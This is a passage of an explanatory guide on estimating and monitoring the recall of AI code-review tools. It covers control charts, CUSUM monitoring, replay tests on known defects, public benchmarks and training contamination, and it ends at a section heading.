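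A defect count can change when the counting rules change, as happened recently with Mozilla's Firefox browser. CVE numbers identify publicly known vulnerabilities. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 316 bugs that Mozilla had found internally, but they appeared under just three CVE numbers, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026). Firefox 159, released in October, listed 167 CVEs (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). Anyone who tracked only CVE numbers could mistake the new rule for a surge in vulnerabilities. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that these counts aren't a reliable measure of security anyway, because vendors don't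 have to assign a CVE to a vulnerability they discover themselves.

A tool can raise its rate with false alarms, by flagging almost anything suspicious. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents examine the same code for vulnerabilities and the system reports a problem if any agent does. On a benchmark of Python vulnerabilities, it caught 82.7%, but only 48.8% of its reports were right. A single fine-tuned model caught 81.3%, and 63.9% of its reports were right. For every 100 vulnerabilities present, the multi-agent system therefore produces about 170 reports and the single model about 127, a third more reports for one or two extra vulnerabilities. The designers accepted this because they consider a missed vulnerability worse than an unnecessary review, which is reasonable for security work. But a team that compared the two systems' report rates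 without confirming the reports would greatly overestimate the improvement.

### What Anthropic's figures imply

After Anthropic introduced its review tool, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The new rate is more than three times the old one, so this comparison doesn't limit the tool's recall to anything below 100%. But if 54% of pull requests contain something that deserves a substantive comment, the old process commented on at most 16 ÷ 54, or about 30%, of the pull requests that deserved one.

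That 30% depends on the other explanations for a higher rate, and the announcement has enough detail to test some of them.

False alarms can't account for much of the increase if the engineers are right that under 1% of findings are incorrect. According to Anthropic, the tool raises an average of 7.5 issues on pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 0.5 on those with fewer than 50. Even if it averaged 7.5 issues on every pull request, at most 7.5 findings per 100 pull requests would be wrong. Removing them would leave at least 46.5% of pull requests with a correct finding and raise the ceiling for the old process only from 30% to 34%.

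A shift towards larger pull requests can't explain the whole increase either. Suppose that in the past every pull request had fewer than 50 changed lines. The tool finds something in 31% of such pull requests today, nearly twice the old rate of 16%. In this extreme case, the old process would have commented on at most 52% of the pull requests that deserved a comment.

It's harder to rule out that the code itself got worse. Engineers now produce far more code, and a small pull request today may contain more defects than one of the same size did before. Anthropic also doesn't define "substantive" or say how severe the findings were. In a customer's project, the tool reported an old bug in code next to the code the pull request changed. Finding such bugs is valuable, but a human reviewer wouldn't usually look for them, so counting them raises the tool's rate relative to the human rate.

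Earlier reviewers may have been able to find many of the problems they didn't mention. Anthropic says its customers' developers are stretched thin and that many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads", so a rate like 16% may reflect how little time reviewers had.

The tool's own recall is even harder to infer from these figures. If nearly all the comments are its own, the tool must comment on at least 46.5% of the defective pull requests, since at most 100% of pull requests can be defective. This minimum is much higher than the 5.4% in the running example, but it applies to pull requests rather than individual defects, so a large pull request in which the tool finds seven defects counts as caught whether it contains eight or thirty.

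One user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* objected that Claude both writes the code and reviews it. If Claude tends to overlook the same mistakes when writing and reviewing, the tool could miss many defects without affecting the published figures.

### Steady counts that hide growing misses

Some AI models find one or two defects in a file and overlook the rest. To test this, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, had a language model rewrite real source files to contain one, three, five or nine security flaws. They then asked five models to list every type of flaw in each file. The table below shows the results for one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, on files written in C. The last two columns are the study's recall figures multiplied by the number of flaws.

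| Flaws per file | Recall | Found per file | Missed per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 23.6% | 0.71 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 21.3% | 1.07 | 3.93 |
| 9 | 14.6% | 1.31 | 7.69 |

When each file had three flaws instead of one, the model found almost exactly as many flaws as before and missed more than seven times as many. A team that tracked findings per file would see almost no change. Measuring precision wouldn't reveal the missed flaws either, because every flaw the model reported in these files was one the researchers had planted.

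The researchers call this tendency *count bias*. It was weaker in the best model, Llama-3.3-70B, but that model's recall on C files still fell from 94% with one flaw to 46% with nine. Its count rose from about 0.9 to 4.2 per file, much more slowly than the number of flaws.

*MultiVulnBench*, a 2026 conference paper by Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, reports the same pattern in 20,000 files. The two papers share several authors and some identical figures, so the later one isn't independent confirmation. It also describes the effect as universal, but in the earlier paper's Python results, most models' recall dropped between one and three flaws and then recovered, and Llama's was higher with nine flaws (59%) than with one (51%). One model's Python results are identical to its C results in every column, probably because of a copying error.

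Current tools may do better. The models in the study are old by now, they had only one attempt at each file, and nine planted flaws in one file is unusual. But a team can check for count bias with little effort by fixing everything the tool reports in a file and running it again. If the second run finds defects that were already in the file during the first run, the first run was incomplete.

Count bias also makes the choice of unit more important. The share of files with at least one finding can stay high even when the tool misses most of the defects in each file, so a team should also compare the number of defects found per file with the human baseline.

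### AI-written code and the defect rate

Many teams started using AI to write code at about the same time they started using it for review. The old baseline may not fit AI-written code, and studies disagree about whether such code has a higher or lower defect rate.

The highest estimate comes from CodeRabbit, which sells a review tool and so benefits if people worry about AI-written code. *Our new report* (2025) gives averages of 10.83 issues in 320 pull requests that AI had helped to write and 6.45 in 150 that CodeRabbit classed as human-written, a ratio of about 1.7. CodeRabbit sorted the issues with its own categories, which include formatting and naming, and inferred who had written the code from signs of AI involvement. It also reported issues per pull request rather than per line, so part of the difference could be due to the size of the pull requests. Logic and correctness problems,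 which matter more than naming, were 75% more common in the AI group.

Academic studies of merged code have found smaller differences, some of them in favour of AI. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for signs that maintainers had undone a change within 90 days of merging it. Such signs appeared for 11.5% of human-written pull requests, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent. The rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Suspicious security patterns appeared in 2.9% of the AI-written pull requests and 4.6% of the human-written ones. The data end in July 2025, so newer agents may have quite different rates.

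Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people. They traced later bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. The agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to have introduced a bug, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant.

Neither study randomly assigned tasks to people and agents, and developers may give agents the easier work. A more basic problem for a review team is that both studies measured bugs and reverts only in merged code. A review tool checks code before it is merged, including changes that maintainers go on to reject. In Kraishan's data, 54% of Devin's pull requests were merged, compared with 83% of Codex's and 76% of humans'. The defect rates of agent and human code could therefore differ much more among all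 reviewed changes than among the merged ones.

This uncertainty has a large effect on the ceiling. Suppose AI now writes half of the changes in the running example. If AI-written changes are defective half as often as human-written ones, we would expect the old reviewers to find defects in 6% of the new mix, and the tool's 5.4% gives a ceiling of 90%. If AI-written changes are defective 1.7 times as often, the expected rate is 10.8% and the ceiling is 50%. The team can't tell from published studies which case applies, because the defect rate depends on which agent it uses and for what. It needs people to review a random sample of its own AI-written changes.

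### What AI found in heavily reviewed software

Human reviewers can find far fewer defects than are present, as Firefox shows. Security researchers have examined the browser for many years, and Mozilla also runs automated tests that feed it huge numbers of unusual inputs (*fuzzing*). In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still found 22 vulnerabilities in it in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in all of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*).

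A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more bugs, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, including those from other sources, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

The alternative explanations for a higher rate don't fit this case well:

- The system built and ran a test case to demonstrate each suspected bug, so false alarms are unlikely to account for many of the 271.
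- Mozilla rated 180 of the bugs as high-severity and only 11 as low, so most of them weren't trivial.
- A sudden decline in code quality can't explain the old bugs. One of those found in this work was 15 years old and another was 20.

The remaining explanation is better detection, though part of the improvement came from extra effort. Mozilla built a system to run many searches in parallel, and more than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. The comparison is therefore between two whole processes rather than between a model and a person who spent the same amount of time.

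In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the Firefox team says an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it has seen from the AI tool. People had still missed them, even though Firefox gets far more scrutiny than most companies' code. A baseline from ordinary code review could understate the defect rate by even more.

The model's high rate didn't mean it had found everything, either. Mozilla said in May that latent bugs remained. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified another 81 previously undisclosed Firefox vulnerabilities (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Some of these may be in code written after the earlier search, so Mythos Preview didn't necessarily miss all of them.

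Mozilla's searches mostly covered existing files, where bugs had accumulated for years. When a team first runs a tool on old code, the finding rate may start very high and drop as engineers clear the backlog, even if the tool's recall stays the same. The team should record those findings separately, and compare only the findings in new changes with a baseline built from reviews of changes.

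## Charting the finding rate over time

A tool can match the human baseline when a team adopts it and lose recall later, for example when the vendor replaces the underlying model or the team starts writing in another programming language. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other parts of a deployed system that can drift, such as its retrieval system, the software tools it calls and its rules for refusing requests. Plotting the finding rate every week may reveal a loss, but the rate also varies by chance, so the team needs a rule for deciding which changes to investigate.

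In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart worked out a rule for deciding which variations in an industrial process to investigate. Any stable process varies a little for many small reasons, which statisticians call common causes. Occasionally something specific changes the process, which they call a special cause. A Shewhart chart has a centre line, usually the average, and limits three standard deviations (sigma) above and below it. People investigate only the points outside the limits.

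*The CHEWMA Chart*, which applies the method to the climate around cultural heritage, describes a first phase of estimating normal variation from a period when the process worked as expected and a second phase of plotting new samples against it. Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026) warn in *The I′-chart* that the control limits are less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points, which is around half a year of weekly data.

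Suppose the software team replaces its tool with a better one. The new tool reviews 200 changes a week and produces confirmed findings in 8% of them, the same rate as the earlier human reviewers.

### Choosing a chart

The right chart depends on how the team counts findings and how rare they are. In the formulas below, n is the number of changes in the week, p̄ is the average share of changes with a finding, and ū is the average number of defects per change.

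| Chart | What it plots | Centre line | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-chart | Share of changes with at least one confirmed finding | p̄ | p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄ × (1 − p̄) ÷ n) |
| u-chart | Confirmed defects per change | ū | ū ± 3 × √(ū ÷ n) |
| g-chart | Number of changes from one finding to the next | 1 ÷ p̄ | Upper limit: ln(0.00135) ÷ ln(1 − p̄) |

The p-chart suits the running example. A u-chart is better if the team cares about every defect in a change, since a tool with count bias can report one defect and miss the rest. The u-chart's formula assumes that defects occur independently, so a single change with seven related defects can put a week outside the limits.

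Both charts need wider limits in weeks with fewer changes. Anhøj and colleagues give an example from a clinic for children with diabetes. In April 2020, the first month of Denmark's Covid-19 lockdown, the clinic saw far fewer patients than usual. The average blood-sugar reading for that month was outside the limits on a chart that didn't adjust for patient numbers, but within them on one that did. For the software team, the lower limit isn't above zero in a holiday week with fewer than 104 changes, so even a week without any findings can't raise an alarm.

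### How long a p-chart takes to show a loss

With 200 changes a week and a baseline of 8%, the standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 200), or 1.9 percentage points. The limits are three standard errors from the baseline, at about 2.2% and 13.8%. The team expects 16 changes with findings in a normal week and investigates if there are four or fewer, or 28 or more.

If the tool's recall halves and the finding rate drops to 4%, the team should expect eight findings a week, and the count falls to four or fewer in only 9.5% of weeks. The average wait for an alarm is therefore about ten weeks, or 2,100 changes. During that time the tool misses around 84 defective changes that it would have caught before. There is also a one-in-ten chance that 23 weeks pass without an alarm.

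Smaller losses take much longer to show. If the tool loses a quarter of its recall and the rate falls to 6%, the average wait is about 157 weeks, or three years. Anhøj and colleagues note that Shewhart charts are relatively insensitive to small or gradual shifts.

One remedy is to look at runs of points as well as single ones. *Sense and sensibility* illustrates this with a chart on which no point crosses a limit but 13 in a row fall below the centre line, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. If the team also investigates whenever eight weeks in a row fall below 8%, it will notice the drop to 6% after about 18 weeks on average. This rule causes a false alarm about once in 890 weeks.

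### When findings are rare

The team may want a separate chart for serious defects, which are much rarer. If the tool finds one in 0.5% of changes, the p-chart's lower limit stays at zero until a batch contains about 1,800 changes, or nine weeks of work. (The limit is above zero only if n is more than 9 × (1 − p̄) ÷ p̄.) Even then, only a batch with no serious findings would fall below the limit. If recall halved, about one batch in 90 would be empty, so the average wait for an alarm would be more than 15 years.

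A g-chart counts the changes between one finding and the next, so it doesn't need batches. According to *Control chart for geometrically distributed data based on Bayesian fast double bootstrap*, Kaminsky and colleagues introduced the g-chart because ordinary charts often give too many false alarms or miss real shifts when events are rare. At a finding rate of 0.5%, the average gap is 200 changes, and 99.865% of gaps are shorter than about 1,320. *Does a Starting Positive End-Expiratory Pressure of 8 cmH2O Decrease the Probability* uses the same 99.865% limit for the days between complications in patients on ventilators. Longer gaps there mean fewer complications, but a long gap for a review tool may mean that the tool has stopped finding serious defects.

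If the tool stopped finding serious defects altogether, the team would know within seven weeks. If its recall halved, the team would find out after an average of about 10,400 changes, or a year. That is far better than 15 years but still slow, because at the lower rate the tool would report only 26 serious defects a year.

### Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM chart

A p-chart treats each week separately, so a week with six findings followed by another with five raises no alarm. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence instead. It keeps a running score that starts at zero, changes after every item and never goes below zero:

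new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + weight)

The weight measures how much better a 4% finding rate explains the latest result than an 8% rate does. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the weights for hospitals, where each adverse event raises the score. For a review tool the bad sign is a lack of findings, so the signs are reversed:

- A change without a finding adds ln(0.96 ÷ 0.92), or 0.043.
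- A change with a finding adds ln(0.04 ÷ 0.08), or −0.693.

One finding therefore cancels the rise in the score from about 16 changes without one. At the normal rate of 8%, there is a finding every 12 or 13 changes, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 4% there is one every 25 changes, and the score climbs by an average of 0.013 per change.

If the team investigates when the score reaches 6, it will notice the drop to 4% after about 400 changes on average, or two weeks, and will get a false alarm about once every 32,000 changes, or three years. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the choice of threshold as a balance between these two intervals. A high threshold is better here, because raising it by one makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer but delays detection by only about 76 changes.

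The p-chart's three-sigma limit gives a false low alarm only about once in 3,700 weeks, so it would be unfair to conclude that the CUSUM is five times faster. The table compares the charts at several settings, counting only alarms for a low rate.

| Chart and rule | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after a drop to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| p-chart, 4 or fewer findings in a week | 3,700 weeks | 10.5 weeks |
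| CUSUM, threshold 9.1 | 3,700 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| p-chart, 6 or fewer findings | 330 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 6 | 160 weeks | 2.0 weeks |
| p-chart, 7 or fewer findings | 126 weeks | 2.2 weeks |

When false alarms are equally rare, the CUSUM detects a change about three times as fast as the standard p-chart. But a team that can tolerate a false alarm every two or three years gets nearly the same speed from a p-chart with a tighter limit. The p-chart may be the better choice for a small team, because everyone understands a rule like "seven or fewer findings in a week".

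*Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, notes that CUSUM weights of this kind are optimal in terms of average run length, the average number of items before an alarm. They are optimal only for the size of drop they are set to detect, so the team has to decide in advance which size matters most.

The CUSUM is also sensitive to errors in the baseline. The 8% baseline came from 2,400 past changes, and the true rate could easily be 7%. In that case, a CUSUM with a threshold of 6 would give a false alarm about every 6,000 changes rather than every 32,000, so the team would investigate a healthy tool about once every 30 weeks.

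### When the rate varies more than chance allows

The formulas assume that every change has the same chance of a finding, independent of the others. In practice, the weekly rate varies more than they predict. A programmer may copy the same mistake into a dozen changes, or the engineer who confirms findings may go on holiday and leave the job to someone stricter. Statisticians call this extra variation *overdispersion*.

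If a team ignores overdispersion, the limits are too narrow and normal weeks look like problems. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023) show this in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, using audit data on heart procedures in England and Wales. They compared hospitals rather than weeks, but the formula for the limits is almost the same. The standard method flagged several more hospitals as outliers than the methods that allowed for overdispersion.

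A common correction for p-charts comes from the statistician David Laney. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the steps:

1. Express each week's distance from the centre line in standard errors.
2. Average the absolute differences between one week's value and the next.
3. Divide the average by 1.128, and multiply the standard error by the result.

If the weeks vary only by chance, the result is about 1 and the limits hardly move. If the result is 1.5, the standard error in the running example rises from 1.9 to 2.9 points and the lower limit falls below zero, so no weekly rate can be low enough to trigger an alarm. The team would have to plot longer periods. With four weeks per point and the same correction, the lower limit would be 3.7%.

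*Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* recommends statistical correction only as a last resort, after a search for missing variables that might explain the variation. This is good advice for review tools too. If the tool crashed on large files in some of the weeks the team used to set the limits, Laney's correction would count those weeks as normal variation and widen the limits, and the team would be less likely to notice the next crash.

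Overdispersion also makes a CUSUM give more false alarms than calculated. To correct for this, a team can simulate thousands of histories by drawing weeks at random from its own records, run the CUSUM on each, and choose a threshold that gives an acceptable number of alarms.

### Limits that follow the case mix

Some of the extra variation comes from the mix of work, which a team can measure. In the team's past reviews, people found defects in 4% of small changes and 16% of large ones. If 80% of this week's 200 changes are small, the expected rate is 6.4% and the lower limit is about 1.3%. If half are large, the expected rate is 10% and the lower limit is about 3.8%. Seven findings (3.5%) would therefore trigger an alarm with the second mix but not the first, while a chart with fixed limits would not flag them in either case.

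A CUSUM can make this adjustment for each change. If p is the expected finding rate for that kind of change and the team wants to detect a halving of the odds, the weights are:

- without a finding: −ln(1 − p + 0.5p)
- with a finding: ln(0.5) − ln(1 − p + 0.5p)

A large change without a finding adds 0.083 to the score, while a small one adds 0.020, because finding nothing in a small change is less surprising.

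In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried almost exactly this on two commercial AI tools that read chest X-rays. They used older X-rays from two National Health Service trusts in the UK to simulate live use. For each type of abnormality, they estimated how often the tool would normally report it in patients of a given age and sex. They then used adjusted CUSUM charts to look for "underfinding", defined as a halving of the odds of a positive report, and "overfinding", defined as a doubling. For each threshold, they simulated 5,000 histories of a stable tool and chose a value at which about 5% gave a false alarm.

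The tools' reporting rates were stable for most abnormalities. This shows that a hospital can run such charts, but not that they would catch a real loss, because neither vendor updated its model during the study. The CUSUM results come from only one site because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it at the other site. A team that wants to investigate alarms should keep its records for longer than 30 days.

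The more charts a team keeps, the more false alarms it should expect. If it has separate charts for 20 types of defect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, it should expect about one false alarm annually.

*A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* adjusts for the year and the season as well as for patients' characteristics. Adjusting for the season seems sensible for a software team whose work changes before each release. But if the team fits a yearly trend to the tool's own finding rate, a slow decline in recall also lowers the expected rate, which can hide the decline.

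It also helps to chart the tool's inputs. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) divides monitoring into tests for shifts in the data and tests for a decline in performance. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, charts of image features detected a simulated switch from adult to child chest X-rays within a day. Such a chart doesn't require confirmed findings, so it can give a warning before the finding rate changes. A software team could plot the average size of its code changes or the share in each programming language.

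The simplest useful chart shows how many items the tool has processed. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly count fell to zero for two of them, in one case because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan and the software stopped sending those scans to the algorithm. A finding rate wouldn't show this kind of failure clearly. If a review tool silently skips a fifth of the changes, its findings per reviewed change stay the same, so the team should compare the number reviewed with the number submitted.

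### When the tool affects the data used to judge it

A chart of the finding rate can mislead if the tool changes how people behave. Programmers who learn that the tool always flags missing input checks may start adding them before submitting code. The finding rate then falls even though recall is unchanged. Reviewers who trust the tool may also be less careful with changes it passed and report fewer of the defects it missed.

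Researchers call this kind of feedback *performativity*, and it is a serious problem in medicine. Suppose an algorithm flags a patient as likely to return to hospital within 30 days. The clinician schedules an early follow-up appointment, the patient stays well, and the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

Two papers brought causal inference, the study of what would have happened under a different decision, into the monitoring of such algorithms. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) developed a CUSUM for this setting in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) compared several charts in the companion paper, *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, and said the CUSUM paper was the only other work they knew of on monitoring under performativity.

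The researchers simulated patients whose risk of readmission suddenly rose, making the algorithm's predictions wrong. They tested six charts that adjusted for the clinicians' decisions and a naive one that didn't. The naive chart detected the change fastest when the risk rose for all patients, partly because the algorithm's apparent precision had already dropped when clinicians began to act on its warnings. In other scenarios it was one of the slowest, so a team that tried it on a single scenario could easily misjudge it.

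One remedy is to let chance partly determine which patients get a follow-up appointment. If the researchers know the probabilities, they can weight each outcome to undo the effect of the clinicians' choices. A software team could have people check a random one in twenty of the changes the tool passed, and count each defect they find as twenty. But in the simulations, randomised data made detection faster only when the risk had changed for patients who received the follow-up, and slower when it had changed for those who didn't.

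The CUSUM paper shows that a team can sometimes do without randomisation, because under certain conditions a bias that stays constant over time cancels out when the team looks only for changes. For example, if engineers always reject one real finding in ten by mistake, every rate on the chart is 10% too low, but the rate still halves when recall halves. The same error would distort the comparison with human reviewers.

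However, people's errors may change over time. Luis and colleagues also asked radiographers and radiologists to accept or reject the X-ray tools' reports in ten sessions over three months. Agreement was stable at one site but rose at the other, which the researchers interpret as a sign of growing automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Each site had only four readers, so this is weak evidence about readers in general. But if the engineers who confirm a review tool's findings become less critical in the same way, the confirmed finding rate could stay steady while the number of real findings falls. The team can test for this by mixing some old findings, already judged wrong, into the engineers' queue.

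*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test for whether an algorithm's predictions change the outcomes, and suggests repeating it periodically because the result may change.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor the text that an AI system writes. A program looks for a possible change in the outputs so far, then bets that the next output will show it too. It settles each bet by comparing the new output with a set of old ones. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy wins on average, so large winnings are evidence of a change. The mathematical guarantee on false alarms holds only as the set of old outputs grows large, but 30 were enough in the experiments.

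The researchers tested the method on clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure. In a review tool, this approach might reveal that security comments have become rarer even if the total number of findings is steady. But the change it detects may be an improvement. Many of the rheumatologists who used the notes said the update had made the notes better organised and less cluttered.

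### Resetting the chart after a model change

When a team switches to a new model, the old limits may no longer fit. If the new model finds more defects, every week's finding rate could be above the upper limit. Teams usually *reset* the chart by calculating a new centre line and limits from the weeks after the switch.

A reset can also hide a loss of recall, which a later case shows an upgrade can cause. Suppose an upgrade reduces the finding rate from 8% to 5%, and the team resets the chart after a few months. With a centre line of 5%, the lower limit is about 0.4%, and weeks with around ten findings look normal. Another upgrade could lower the rate to 3.5%, and another reset would make that look normal too. Automatic resets don't solve the problem. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that fixed baselines flag legitimate change, while baselines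 that move with the data can miss a harmful change if it is slow enough.

It is safer to run the old and new models on the same changes for a few weeks before the switch. Because the defects are the same for both models, any difference in their confirmed finding rates is a difference in recall. If the old model has confirmed findings in 80 of 1,000 changes and the new one in 50, the new model's recall is 62.5% of the old one's. The team should understand why recall differs before it resets the centre line, and it should keep the old line on the chart so that people can still see the original level after several upgrades.

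A team can only link a change in the finding rate to a new model version if it knows when the version changed. Zhou and colleagues say that updates to AI products are often unannounced. A team that buys its review tool from a vendor should record the model version with every review, if the vendor provides it, and ask for notice of changes.

### Tools that were poor from the start

All these charts detect shifts in the finding rate, so a tool whose recall has been low since its first day looks stable. If 10% of changes are defective and the tool has always caught 30% of them, its finding rate stays around 3%. The team calculates the centre line from weeks at that rate, so nearly every point falls within the limits. Years without an alarm would show only that the finding rate had not changed much.

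The team can draw the human baseline on the same chart, adjusted for each week's case mix. A tool that stays at 3% when the earlier reviewers would have reached 8% will then look low from the first month. But the baseline has the same weaknesses as any comparison with past reviewers, who also missed defects. To measure the tool's recall directly, the team needs to run it on work with known defects.

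## Testing the tool on defects already known

The known defects can come from old work (replay), or someone can plant them in copies of current work (seeding). In both cases, the team counts how many the tool reports.

### Replaying old reviews

The software team in the running example has 192 past changes in which reviewers confirmed a defect. To test the tool on them, the team restores each change to its state before the review, without the comments or the fix, and runs the tool with its normal settings. If the tool can search the whole codebase, the team must also restore the codebase to its state before the review, because today's version contains the fix. Someone then compares the tool's reports with the recorded defects and counts a report only if it describes the same problem, since a report about the right line can concern something else.

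Suppose the tool finds the recorded defect in 130 of the 192 changes, or 68%. This result is stronger evidence than a gap between two finding rates, because the tool and the reviewers looked at the same changes. Neither cleaner code nor a different mix of large and small changes can explain the 62 misses. Engineers can also read the 62 missed defects and look for a pattern, such as a programming language the tool handles badly.

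The result is also more precise. The 95% interval for 130 out of 192 runs from 61% to 74%, compared with 50% to 90% for the earlier ratio of two finding rates. The team doesn't have to guess the reviewers' recall, as long as the defects that reviewers found are no easier for the tool to find than the ones they missed.

### Results from public test sets

Researchers have built public test sets from the review histories of open-source projects. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) contains 350 pull requests from 65 projects, each with at least two substantive comments from human reviewers. Kumar excluded pull requests in which AI had written more than 30% of the comments, then tested eight models on a sample of 100, giving them the changed lines and a short summary. According to the abstract, the models found 15% to 31% of the issues people had raised, but the results table gives a range of 21% to 31%.

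Every model scored lower overall when it was also given surrounding code and test outlines. The models were instructed to report four to six issues per pull request, which may have limited recall on pull requests with more. Kumar had no human score for comparison but suggests, based on earlier research, that a second human reviewer might find 50% to 70% of the issues.

*CR-Bench-v2*, published in November 2026, starts from bug reports instead. It traces each bug back to the pull request that introduced it, then checks whether an AI reviewer finds the bug there. The researchers tested four models on 174 of the 584 pull requests in the full set. Each model reviewed the code changes first in a single attempt, then with a chance to reread the code and revise its review. The second method raised every model's recall.

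The two best models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about 33% of the known defects with the second method. They did better on high-severity defects (46% and 49%) than on medium-severity ones (27% and 26%). These systems couldn't run the code, and OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, so current tools may do considerably better.

The two test sets bias a comparison with human reviewers in opposite directions. *SWE-PRBench* contains only issues that human reviewers raised, so those reviewers would score 100% on it. The original reviewers would score 0% on *CR-Bench-v2*, because it contains only defects they missed. A tool that finds a third of the defects people missed could be a valuable second reviewer but would be a poor replacement for the first.

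Recall also depends heavily on the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 31% of the issues in Kumar's test but 63% in a test by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *From Static to Dynamic*, tested seven models on 2,269 reviews that had gone through several rounds, and recall ranged from 34% to 63%. The models could read the discussion from earlier rounds, which already mentioned some of the defects. About two-thirds of the defects in that test concerned matters such as naming, documentation, code structure and missing tests rather than faulty behaviour.

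Defects in short programs are much easier for models to catch. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave six models short Python and Java programs with their written requirements, and the models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs. Some of the difference is because these models were newer than those in the other tests. Still, a team that tested its tool only on short programs like these could greatly overestimate how well it would do on real pull requests.

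Vendors' own tests deserve extra caution. Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, reports that the review tool Greptile had a recall of 82% in its maker's test and 45% in a competitor's test on the same five projects. The competitor said it had expanded and corrected the original data. Jai's employer also sells a review tool, but the gap is a good reason for a team to test tools on known defects from its own past code.

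### Defects that nobody recorded

A replay can only count defects that people know about. Suppose the team knows of 60 defects that escaped into production, besides the 192 that reviewers caught, and the tool finds 24 of those 60 (40%). The defects that reviewers missed seem to be harder for the tool too, so 68% is too high an estimate of its overall recall.

The team can combine the two results by assuming a value for the reviewers' recall. If the reviewers caught 60% of all defects, and the tool finds the rest at the same rate as it found the 60 known escapes, its recall is (60% × 68%) + (40% × 40%), or about 57%. This estimate may be too high, because defects that nobody has found may be harder to detect than the known escapes.

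The combined list is a poor way to compare the tool with the reviewers. The tool found 154 of the 252 known defects (61%) and the reviewers found 192 (76%), but most of those defects are on the list only because a reviewer found them.

The record can also make a tool's precision look too low, because some apparent false alarms may be real defects that people missed. Kumar's scoring allows for this by labelling a correct observation "plausible" rather than wrong when no human made it.

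In Farrag's study, models asked only for a verdict seemed to reject 10.6% of the programs labelled correct. Further checks showed that many of the rejected programs were defective, and correcting the labels lowered the figure to 3.7%. In all, Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier audit of the labels. In one of the original collections, the test code defined the checks but never ran them, so 252 buggy programs passed.

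A team should have someone examine any defect the tool reports that isn't in the record of known defects before counting it as a false alarm. Zheng and colleagues instead removed pull requests that were later found to have introduced bugs. This makes the record more complete, but it also removes defects that reviewers missed, which may be the hardest to find.

### Fixes the model may have seen in training

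AI models learn from large amounts of public code, which may include the fixes for the defects in a test set. Researchers call this *contamination*. A model that has seen the corrected version of a file may recognise the faulty version, even if it couldn't find a similar defect in new code. *CR-Bench-v2* warns that contamination could inflate its results, because the projects, bug reports and fixes are all public.

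Kumar tried to reduce the risk of contamination by using recent pull requests, favouring less popular projects and removing pull requests that closely resembled those in known test sets. These steps don't rule it out, so Kumar recommends that future tests use only pull requests merged after a model's training data ends.

A company's private code is less likely than public code to be in a model's training data, but a vendor may train its models on customers' code, and a tool that can search a project's history may find the fix there. The team can check for training contamination by comparing recall on defects from before and after the end of the model's training data. If the tool finds 60 of 100 older defects and 45 of 100 newer ones, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 29. The model may have seen the older defects in training, or the newer ones may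 be harder to find. The newer set may not work for testing the next model, whose training data may include it.

### Estimating the total from planted defects

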